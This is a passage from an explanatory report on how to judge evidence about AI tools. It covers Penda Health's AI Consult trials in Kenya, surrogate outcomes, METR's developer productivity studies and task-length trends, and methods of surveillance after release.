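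Collecting more cases doesn't fix this if they were all found the same way, and some collections include items that aren't cases. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* includes an expert commentary and a review of other research among its numbered "cases". A series is stronger when researchers define a case in advance, search a whole set of records for it and also report on people who used the system without harm. The two hospital studies of chatbots did some of this.

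A few cases can be very strong evidence if coincidence is an unlikely explanation. In 1971, Herbst and colleagues studied eight young women with a type of vaginal cancer that almost never occurs at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer. Eight cases of psychosis in young adults who use chatbots would be far less convincing, because psychosis at that age and chatbot use are both common enough to coincide by chance. Researchers would need to compare much larger groups of users and non-users.

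## What can a trial of an AI tool show?

A randomised trial can show whether giving people an AI tool changed an outcome, for the version tested and at the sites that took part. It is the best evidence that a tool has an effect. But a trial can be too small to detect a useful effect, or it can measure an outcome that matters less than it seems to. Studies of AI Consult, an assistant for clinicians in Kenya, illustrate both problems. One found that the tool reduced errors, but the next found no clear benefit to patients.

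Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic medical records. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. As an officer fills in the record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks it and shows a coloured signal, but the officer still makes every decision. Green means no concerns, and yellow marks a moderate concern that the officer can open or ignore. Red alerts pop up, and the officer has to acknowledge them before continuing.

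### Fewer errors, similar recoveries

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics where the tool was introduced. Penda randomly gave it to half the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which visits involved the tool, then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

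Judging from the published figures, reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those seen without the tool and 3.8% of those seen with it said they weren't feeling better. Chance could easily explain that difference, and about 60% of patients have no recorded answer. Most of the errors evidently didn't stop people from recovering, which makes sense because many illnesses seen in primary care clear up by themselves.

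The reviewers also saw only the record. Pairs of reviewers who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether the treatment contained an error (a score of 0.22, where chance would give 0). Random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller, so it probably didn't create the difference found here. A bigger worry is that the tool prompted clinicians to write more, because a fuller note can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it.

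In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients did better with the tool. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

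Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it, but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 was consistent with no effect.

### Why randomise clinicians?

If the researchers had switched the tool on or off at random for each patient, clinicians would have used what they learned from its alerts in visits where it was off, and patients in the comparison group would have benefited too. Korom and colleagues saw signs of this kind of learning. The share of visits in which the model's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while staying at 45% to 50% among the others.

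Randomising clinicians reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because colleagues in the same clinic talk to each other. Penda had also used an earlier version of AI Consult since February 2024, and the trial started four days after the 2025 study ended, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from the tool. That would make its effect look smaller.

It also costs precision. Some clinicians get better results than others, so 90 patients of one clinician provide less information than 90 patients who each saw a different one. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect,

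1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of patients who share one. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5. With about 90 patients per clinician, this corresponds to a ρ of only 0.006, yet it reduces the 9,347 patients in the analysis to the equivalent of about 6,200 independent ones.

### Why adjustment reversed the result

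The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds were 23% lower. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. It probably arose because the two groups of patients were distributed differently across clinics. At Zimmerman, the largest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, 90 saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. Such an imbalance can occur by chance when each clinic has only about six officers.

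If failures were more common at clinics where most patients were in the tool group, the raw comparison would count the clinics' problems against the tool. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

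The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients went to the clinic with more failures. The trial's main analysis avoids this problem by adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect. But that estimate is fragile, because there were only 196 failures, about two per officer.

The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of 16 clinics. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them, so this is weaker evidence than 14 independent successes would be.

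News coverage gave different impressions of whether treatment failures fell or rose. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease that wasn't statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw rates, 2.2% and 2.0%, which suggest a slight rise.

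### No significant effect isn't proof of no effect

The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 means the data fit anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. The p-value of 0.13 is too high to rule out chance, but the best single estimate is still a reduction, not "no effect".

Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest, but that depends on what counts as modest, because only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure without the tool. The absolute range includes a halving of failures, although the interval for the odds ratio, which comes from a different statistical model, just excludes it.

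The trial was too small to settle the matter. A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant result if a given effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To detect a fall in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂ with that power, the number of patients needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.0%, which the researchers planned for, requires about 2,300 patients per group. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% requires about 10,800. Halving the effect more than quadruples the required number because the calculation divides by the square of the difference. A design effect of 1.5 raises the 10,800 to 16,200 per group, or 32,400 patients in total. If the tool reduces failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial the size of the researchers' had only about a one in three chance of showing it.

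Agweyu and colleagues partly blame a lower event rate than they had expected, but they had planned for 2% in the control group and got 2.0%. The more important mistake was expecting the tool to halve treatment failures. The 2025 study found only 13% fewer treatment errors. Even if every treatment failure resulted from such an error, a 13% reduction would lower the rate from 2.0% to 1.74%, and detecting that would take about 43,000 patients per group before allowing for clustering. However, the researchers had to plan their trial before the 2025 study's results were available.

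Measuring more serious outcomes would have made the problem worse. In the control group, 17 of 4,654 patients died or went to hospital. Detecting a 25% reduction in that rate would take about 60,000 patients per group, again before adjusting for clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The team decided not to extend their trial.

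Small amounts of missing data also matter more when failures are rare. The researchers lost track of 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the control group. That is about 1% of patients, but the tool group had only 102 failures, so the result could shift if the missing patients did unusually badly or well.

### Better notes and ignored warnings

The trial's clearest result was that records were rated better when the officer had the tool. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing whether the officer had it. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the note. The intervals for all three were well above 1.

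These ratings may overstate how much care improved, because officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record. Measures of what patients received changed less. Among patients with a high fever, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, and correct use of antibiotics was similar. The tool also had no clear effect on the treatment of newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, while running the model cost about $0.04 per patient. But the researchers only decided to analyse spending after the trial, so this result needs confirming.

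Officers often didn't fully follow the tool's advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert, and rated 92% of its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officer's decision on whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

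Like the trial of AI scribes, this one therefore measured the effect of offering the tool, not of using it fully. How a clinic introduces the tool could matter as much as the model. In the first month of the 2025 study, when clinicians had only initial training, treatment errors fell by 4%, and the confidence interval included no effect. Penda then started coaching clinicians and telling them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and treatment errors fell by 13%. The later trial added no such incentives.

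### When a better measurement means more deaths

Ratings of notes are a surrogate outcome, since people care about them mainly as a sign of better health. A famous warning about surrogates comes from heart medicine. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors gave many of these patients drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting this to save lives.

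The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. Researchers randomised patients to keep taking a drug or get a placebo only after checking that the drug suppressed their extra beats, so it had already worked on the surrogate in every randomised patient. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count for two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on one of these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

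The extra beats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs didn't prevent it. A treatment can have effects on the body that the surrogate doesn't capture, and those effects can outweigh any benefit. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) describes later cases, such as rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that lowered blood sugar but that later research linked to more heart attacks.

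Similarly, an AI tool might improve notes by prompting clinicians to fill gaps, but its green signals might also make them less likely to question a wrong diagnosis. Nothing in the Kenyan trial suggests that this happened, but a study that measured only the quality of notes couldn't detect it.

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* sets out three levels of evidence for a surrogate. The weakest is a plausible mechanism. The second is an association between the surrogate and the real outcome in individual patients. The extra heartbeats had this level of evidence. The strongest is an association across randomised trials, where treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the real outcome more. Blood pressure meets this standard, because many trials of drugs that lower it have also counted strokes and deaths.

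Even widely used surrogates often fail this test. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which 52% of surrogates had a low correlation (0.7 or less) between the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on survival. A surrogate that works for one treatment or disease may fail for another.

Physicians' ratings of AI-assisted notes have a plausible link to patients' health, since better diagnoses and plans should help some patients. But far too few trials have measured both ratings and health to provide the strongest kind of evidence. The Kenyan trial provides one imprecise data point. It doesn't show that ratings are a bad surrogate either, because even a valid surrogate will often show a significant effect when the real outcome doesn't. In simulations of cancer screening trials, *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* found average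 power of 76% for the surrogate and 37% for deaths from cancer.

Patients' behaviour can be a poor surrogate too. Korom and colleagues found that patients who got inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who got only appropriate ones (12.3%). Perhaps people who leave with the medicine they wanted feel well treated. A clinic that counted visits to competitors as failures could therefore reward bad prescribing.

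### Reviewers who had met the patient

One way to check ratings of notes is to have someone who has examined the patient do the rating. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, did this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, and then wrote a revised plan after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both of the health worker's plans in random order, without being told which was which. This let the researchers compare two plans for the same patient instead of comparing different groups of patients.

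The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients after seeing the model's advice, and reported that it helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The physicians saw much less improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's advice reduced that share by only 0.9 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The share of plans that lacked a needed drug fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the plans also included more useless tests.

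For 59 patients, physicians from a university and a teaching hospital also rated the plans, using only the written records. They found errors 16 points less often in the revised plans. The physicians who had met those 59 patients found them only 4 points less often, which could be chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academic physicians thought the model's advice more valuable. The academic physicians had more training and may have been right about the long-term risks, or the clinic physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to stick to more intensive treatment. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few patients and the researchers had selected them for serious or changed ratings. Still, the gap is a good reason to be careful with the Kenyan ratings, which also came from people who saw only the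 records.

Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After the model's advice, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia, of which one (3.7%) was positive, compared with 11% in the broader testing, so the model didn't help them pick the right patients. For malaria, the advice led them to drop 30 tests that were negative and one that was positive. In the positive case, the model's advice was to start treatment only after making sure the test was positive, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

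The health workers weren't good at filtering the advice, much like the Oxford participants who had to choose among a chatbot's suggestions. About 53% of the model's suggested changes would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 58% of the changes that health workers adopted did.

This study can't show whether the advice would have affected patients' health, because the researchers made sure it never influenced treatment. They also used the physicians' plans as the standard, although physicians missed about as many cases of anaemia as the health workers did.

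### A trial that only had to show "no worse"

A Swedish trial called MASAI produced a more favourable result. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray used to screen for breast cancer. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on 105,934 women randomly assigned to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and helped them spot cancers.

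The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. This outcome is closer to what women care about than the number of cancers found on the scans. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18).

This resembles the Kenyan result, an apparent improvement with an interval that includes the possibility of no effect. But MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most a chosen margin worse than the old one, here 20%. The upper end of its interval was 1.18, below the limit of 1.20, so the trial met its goal. AI Consult's interval ends at 1.08, but its researchers hadn't set a margin in advance, and choosing one after seeing the data would prove little.

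"No worse" is a useful finding when a tool saves work. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. AI Consult, by contrast, adds a step to a visit, so a clinic would usually want evidence that it improves something. The Swedish trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% reduction in these cancers as a fact, but it could easily be due to chance.

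Screening with AI had higher sensitivity, catching 80.5% of cancers compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. If both groups had had the control group's 93 or so interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so higher sensitivity alone doesn't show that women live longer. The trial didn't report deaths from breast cancer, and detecting a difference in those would take more women and many more years.

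### Other clinics, later effects and rare harms

Penda's clinics already had regular audits, peer review and feedback for staff. Older computerised reminders, along with other efforts, had raised their compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90%, which left less for AI Consult to improve. It might help more in a clinic with lower standards, but it might help less if that clinic lacks the recommended drugs or its staff write up their notes after the patient has left. Finding out would require trials in such clinics.

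The trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, so its estimate applies to a model that is well out of date. A newer model may give better advice, but clinicians won't necessarily follow it.

Fourteen days can also be too short to show a tool's benefits and harms. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, she said, she would have sent him home. His cold might well have cleared up within two weeks, in which case the trial would probably have counted the visit as a success with or without the alert. Harms can also take time to appear, for example if clinicians gradually lose skills by relying on the tool.

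Rare harms are the hardest to rule out. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's serious adverse events to AI Consult. By the 3/n rule, seeing no such harm among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,600. If Penda used the tool at all of its roughly 400,000 visits a year, a harm at that rate would affect about 250 patients annually. This estimate assumes that reviewers could recognise a harm caused by the tool, which would be difficult if a green signal had reassured a clinician who would otherwise have investigated further.

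## How long does a finding hold when systems and users change?

An estimate of how much an AI tool helps can go out of date within months, because the model, the people who use it and the work around them all keep changing. Few researchers have repeated a trial with newer models, so there is little evidence on how quickly this happens. One that has is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that studies what AI models can do. Its first trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. Its second suggested a speed-up, but so many programmers were unwilling to work without AI that METR didn't trust the result.

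### The same experiment, six months later

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. Listing the tasks first matters because developers with AI might otherwise split their work into smaller pieces and seem to finish more. The measure was

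average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%) when developers could use AI. The developers had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed developers up in the same setting.

METR restarted its developer productivity experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, estimated that AI reduced the time taken by the returning developers by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

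The intervals for both new results include zero, but the change between the trials is clearer than either result. In the earlier trial, tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it. For the returning developers in the later trial, they took 0.82 times as long, a ratio 31% lower. If the two trials' errors were independent, the published intervals imply a range of roughly 5% to 50% for that drop, so chance within the trials probably doesn't explain all of it.

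That calculation may still understate the uncertainty. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the first trial, models AI's effect as varying between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, results from repeat trials could range from 55% less time to 193% more, even without any progress in AI.

### How refusing to work without AI biases the result

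METR called the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Randomisation makes the two conditions comparable only for tasks that enter the trial, and a developer who submits a task has an even chance of having to do it without AI. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. In surveys, 30% to 50% of participants said they were not submitting some tasks.

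Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take equally long by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30, so the average saving is 21.5%. If the developer keeps 20 of those 30 out of the trial, it contains 70 tasks with a small saving and 10 with a large one, and the average saving is 11.9%. That is little more than half the true figure, even though the coin flips are fair. Recruiting more developers who behave this way would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

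Some developers also declined to take part. If one in five stayed away and would have saved 40%, the true average across all developers would be 25.2%, but the trial's estimate would still be 11.9%. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more people to refuse.

Bias can also enter after tasks are randomly assigned. Some participants were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the tasks they find hardest, the ones they finish make work without AI look faster than it is. Time was also difficult to record for developers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Counting the whole wait would make AI look slower than it was.

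For these reasons, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. This conclusion assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with most, and in the first trial they misjudged AI's average effect by about 40 percentage points. They may still rank tasks correctly, but the trial can't show whether they do, because it has no data on tasks nobody submitted.

A drug trial would have a similar problem if pharmacies already sold the drug. Patients who felt it helped them would have little reason to accept an even chance of a placebo, so the trial would mostly enrol people who expected less from the drug. Developers who hold back tasks from a study are more like a migraine patient who enters a trial for mild headaches but keeps taking the drug outside it for severe ones. Blinding can at least keep patients from learning that they got the placebo and quitting, but developers always know whether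 they have AI.

When a good treatment already exists, medical researchers often compare a new drug with that treatment instead of a placebo. This makes people more willing to join the trial, but the trial then measures the new drug's advantage over the old one rather than over a placebo.

### Asking people instead

In *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, published in May 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of respondents' work instead, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, depending on the question's wording.

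Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do, as METR argues in *Task Substitution and Uplift*. For example, a researcher's experiments might fill a 40-hour week. With AI, they take 36 hours, and the researcher spends the other four making charts that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The experiments now go 1.11 times as fast (40/36). The experiments and charts together would have taken 60 hours without AI, so the week's work as a whole goes 1.5 times as fast (60/40). But if the charts are worth only as much as one hour of experiments, the week's work is worth only 2.5% more (41/40).

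Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, around the time METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. They put the figure at 2 for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The survey and trial results could both be right, since the respondents were not the people in the trial and were estimating value rather than speed. The trend is weaker evidence than three surveys a year apart would be, because all three figures came from one survey, in which respondents recalled the first, based the second on present impressions and guessed the third.

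There are other reasons to doubt these estimates. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial, though they may have overcorrected.

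METR doesn't propose surveys as a replacement for other evidence. It compares the options roughly as follows.

| Evidence | Advantages | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Standard conditions; easy to repeat | May overstate results in use; often cover a narrow range of tasks |
| Randomised trials | Careful control; perhaps good external validity | Very expensive; hard to translate into wider effects |
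| Surveys | Cheap and broad; can ask about things that are otherwise hard to study | People struggle to answer complex questions about quantities |
| Observational data | Very large; fairly cheap; many kinds of task | Selection effects; hard to interpret |

Researchers can repeat a benchmark or a survey soon after a new model comes out. Trials are the slowest to repeat, and METR expects them to become more expensive as doing tasks without AI takes relatively more effort.

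### Models, users and workplaces

Even without selection effects, METR's two trials couldn't have shown why the result changed, because by the second the models were newer, the returning developers had more practice, and many developers had started using agents, which can carry out several steps by themselves.

Researchers can isolate the effect of a change of model by giving different models to similar people at the same time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this kind. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training AI models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody had to work without AI, but the pilot therefore can't show how much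 either model helps compared with no AI. It also used only one task, which had a clear measure of success.

Users can also change while the model stays the same. Only 44% of the developers in METR's first trial had used Cursor, the code editor it provided, before, so some of them may have become faster with practice. *Evolving with AI* (2026), a study of developers' activity logs, gives indirect evidence of changing habits. The number of characters typed rose by about 587 a month among AI users and 75 among non-users. But more typing isn't necessarily more useful work, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

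People may also get worse at working without AI. One of METR's developers compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Suppose a task takes someone an hour with or without AI, and a year later it takes them 75 minutes without AI and still an hour with it. A trial would then find that AI saves 20% of the time, although the person is no faster with AI than before.

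Changes in the surrounding work can be harder to see in a study of individuals. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, up to March 2026. After firms adopted AI agents, developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pieces of work for review. But the number of finished tasks didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. If firms find a faster way to review code, the same agents could have a larger effect on output, and an estimate made before the change would be too low.

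One company may already be getting larger gains. An 11-week METR assessment, summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and there was no comparable company without AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

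### How old is a new result?

METR also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs, usually at a 50% success rate. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. At that pace, it grows about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year.

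METR published its first trial about a month after collecting the last data, but many studies take much longer. The Oxford team recruited people for its experiment on medical advice in 2024 and published it in February 2026, at least 13 months later. Over 13 months, a doubling time of 3.6 months implies twelvefold growth, and even the seven-month doubling time that METR had estimated for 2019 to 2025 implies 3.6-fold growth.

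The estimates depend on the tasks METR uses. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The estimated time horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Even the new set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. ErnestScribbler reanalysed the human completion times behind the estimates and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). The task lengths were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3.

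Progress may be slower in actual work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's benchmark with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the task lengths estimated from the benchmark are 33 times those from OpenAI's data and 41 times those from Google's.

A model that can do tasks ten times as long doesn't make its users ten times as productive. The Oxford result may still hold as models improve, because many of the problems arose in the conversations between people and models. METR's first result was much easier to overturn, because if tasks take 19% longer with AI, cutting the time they take with AI by 16% removes the slowdown.

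### Keeping the evidence current

A rolling trial could test new models as they come out. Researchers would keep recruiting participants, randomly assign each new one to a version then in use, and retain the previous version for a while as a comparison. Medical researchers use a related design called a platform trial. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the British RECOVERY trial added and dropped treatments while it was running. METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 could serve as one round of such a trial for AI.

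Evaluators can link results from successive comparisons. If a task takes 0.9 times as long with version A as by hand, and 0.6 times as long with version B as with A, then it should take 0.54 times as long with B as by hand. But errors accumulate. If each comparison is accurate to within a factor of 1.2 and the errors are independent, a chain of four comparisons is accurate only to within a factor of about 1.4. The first comparison also becomes outdated as people lose practice at working by hand.

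*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a cheaper way to measure how much each new model speeds people up. Researchers would estimate once how long each of 50 tasks takes without AI, then time people doing the tasks with each new model. At about an hour per task, this would cost roughly $10,000 per model, and nobody would have to work without AI. If the original estimates were 50% too high, all the speed-ups would look 50% too large. Comparisons between models would be more reliable because the same error affects both. The tasks could also leak into training data, as benchmark questions do.

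A staggered rollout suits an organisation that plans to give everyone the tool eventually. It divides teams at random into groups that start at different times. Suppose the developer updates the model in July:

| Teams | January–June, old model | July–December, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | First six months with AI | Second six months with AI |
| Group B | No AI yet | First six months with AI |
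| Group C | No AI yet | No AI yet |

From July, groups A and B use the same model, so the difference between them shows the effect of six months' experience. If the work itself hasn't changed, comparing A's early gain over the groups without AI to B's later gain over group C shows how much the new model helps beginners. The design doesn't separate learning from reorganisation, because group A has had more time for both. It also fails if people in group C use AI on their own accounts. Chen and Stratton used differences in when firms adopted AI, but the firms chose those dates themselves, so the results depend on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed similarly.

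Some findings may hold across many model versions. Developers' tendency to overestimate how much AI speeds them up is a good candidate, since it concerns people's judgement as well as the model's ability, but there is little evidence that it persists. To test whether a finding persists, researchers need to measure the same thing each time. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures in studies of AI coding assistants and developer productivity, while individual studies typically used only five. When a new study disagrees with an old one, the model may have changed or the researchers may have measured something else.

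Researchers could report the model version, the users' experience and how the work was organised, and say which changes should prompt a new test. This would be more useful than giving a finding an expiry date. Drug manufacturers set expiry dates by storing samples and checking how long they stay stable, but hardly any AI findings have been retested enough for that, so a date would mostly be a guess. A hospital using an AI scribe could decide to repeat its study when the vendor replaces the model or when staff stop checking every note, and monitor the tool in between for unannounced changes. The size of the effect should matter too. A hospital that needs a scribe to save 5% of doctors' time has more reason to retest after an update if the last trial found a 6% saving than if it found 30%.

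## What can surveillance after release detect?

Surveillance after release can detect harms too rare to show up in a trial and declines in performance that start months after launch. Much of what it produces is a warning rather than a measurement, because reports of a problem can increase even when the problem doesn't. To calculate a rate, researchers need to know how many people used the system and what happened to them. With AI, the developer often has the number of users, while a hospital has the outcomes or no one does.

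Drug-safety researchers have several methods, and most have some counterpart in AI.

| Method | In drug safety | Closest AI counterpart | Who knows the number of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Doctors and patients report suspected side effects | Clinicians report AI errors; volunteers collect press stories | Usually nobody |
| Active searches | Researchers search health records and insurance claims | Searches of health records for mentions of AI | Researchers, if the records note each use |
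| Registries | A central list follows everyone with a certain implant | Very few | The registry |
| Log analysis | None, since a drug company can't observe each dose | Developers search their users' conversations | The developer |
| Tests for decline | Manufacturers retest stored samples | Hospitals compare a model's accuracy now with its accuracy at launch | The hospital |

### When one system gets more than its share of reports

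An agency that receives reports about a drug often doesn't know how many people took it. Statisticians get around this by comparing the mix of reports for different drugs, which they call disproportionality analysis. Take an invented reporting scheme for AI scribes. It has 1,000 reports about Scribe A, of which 30 (3%) concern a wrong drug dose in the note. It has 10,000 reports about all other scribes, of which 100 (1%) concern a wrong dose. The proportional reporting ratio is

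(30 / 1,000) / (100 / 10,000) = 3.

In 2001, Evans and colleagues suggested counting a ratio as a signal if it is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. This statistic measures how far the counts depart from an equal mix. Here it is about 31, so chance is a poor explanation.

But this doesn't mean that Scribe A triples the risk of a wrong dose. Suppose doctors used Scribe A in 10 million visits and the other scribes in 20 million. Scribe A would then have the lower rate, with 3 wrong-dose reports per million visits compared with 5 for the others. Wrong doses would make up a larger share of its reports only because it gets far fewer reports overall (100 per million visits, compared with 500 for the others).

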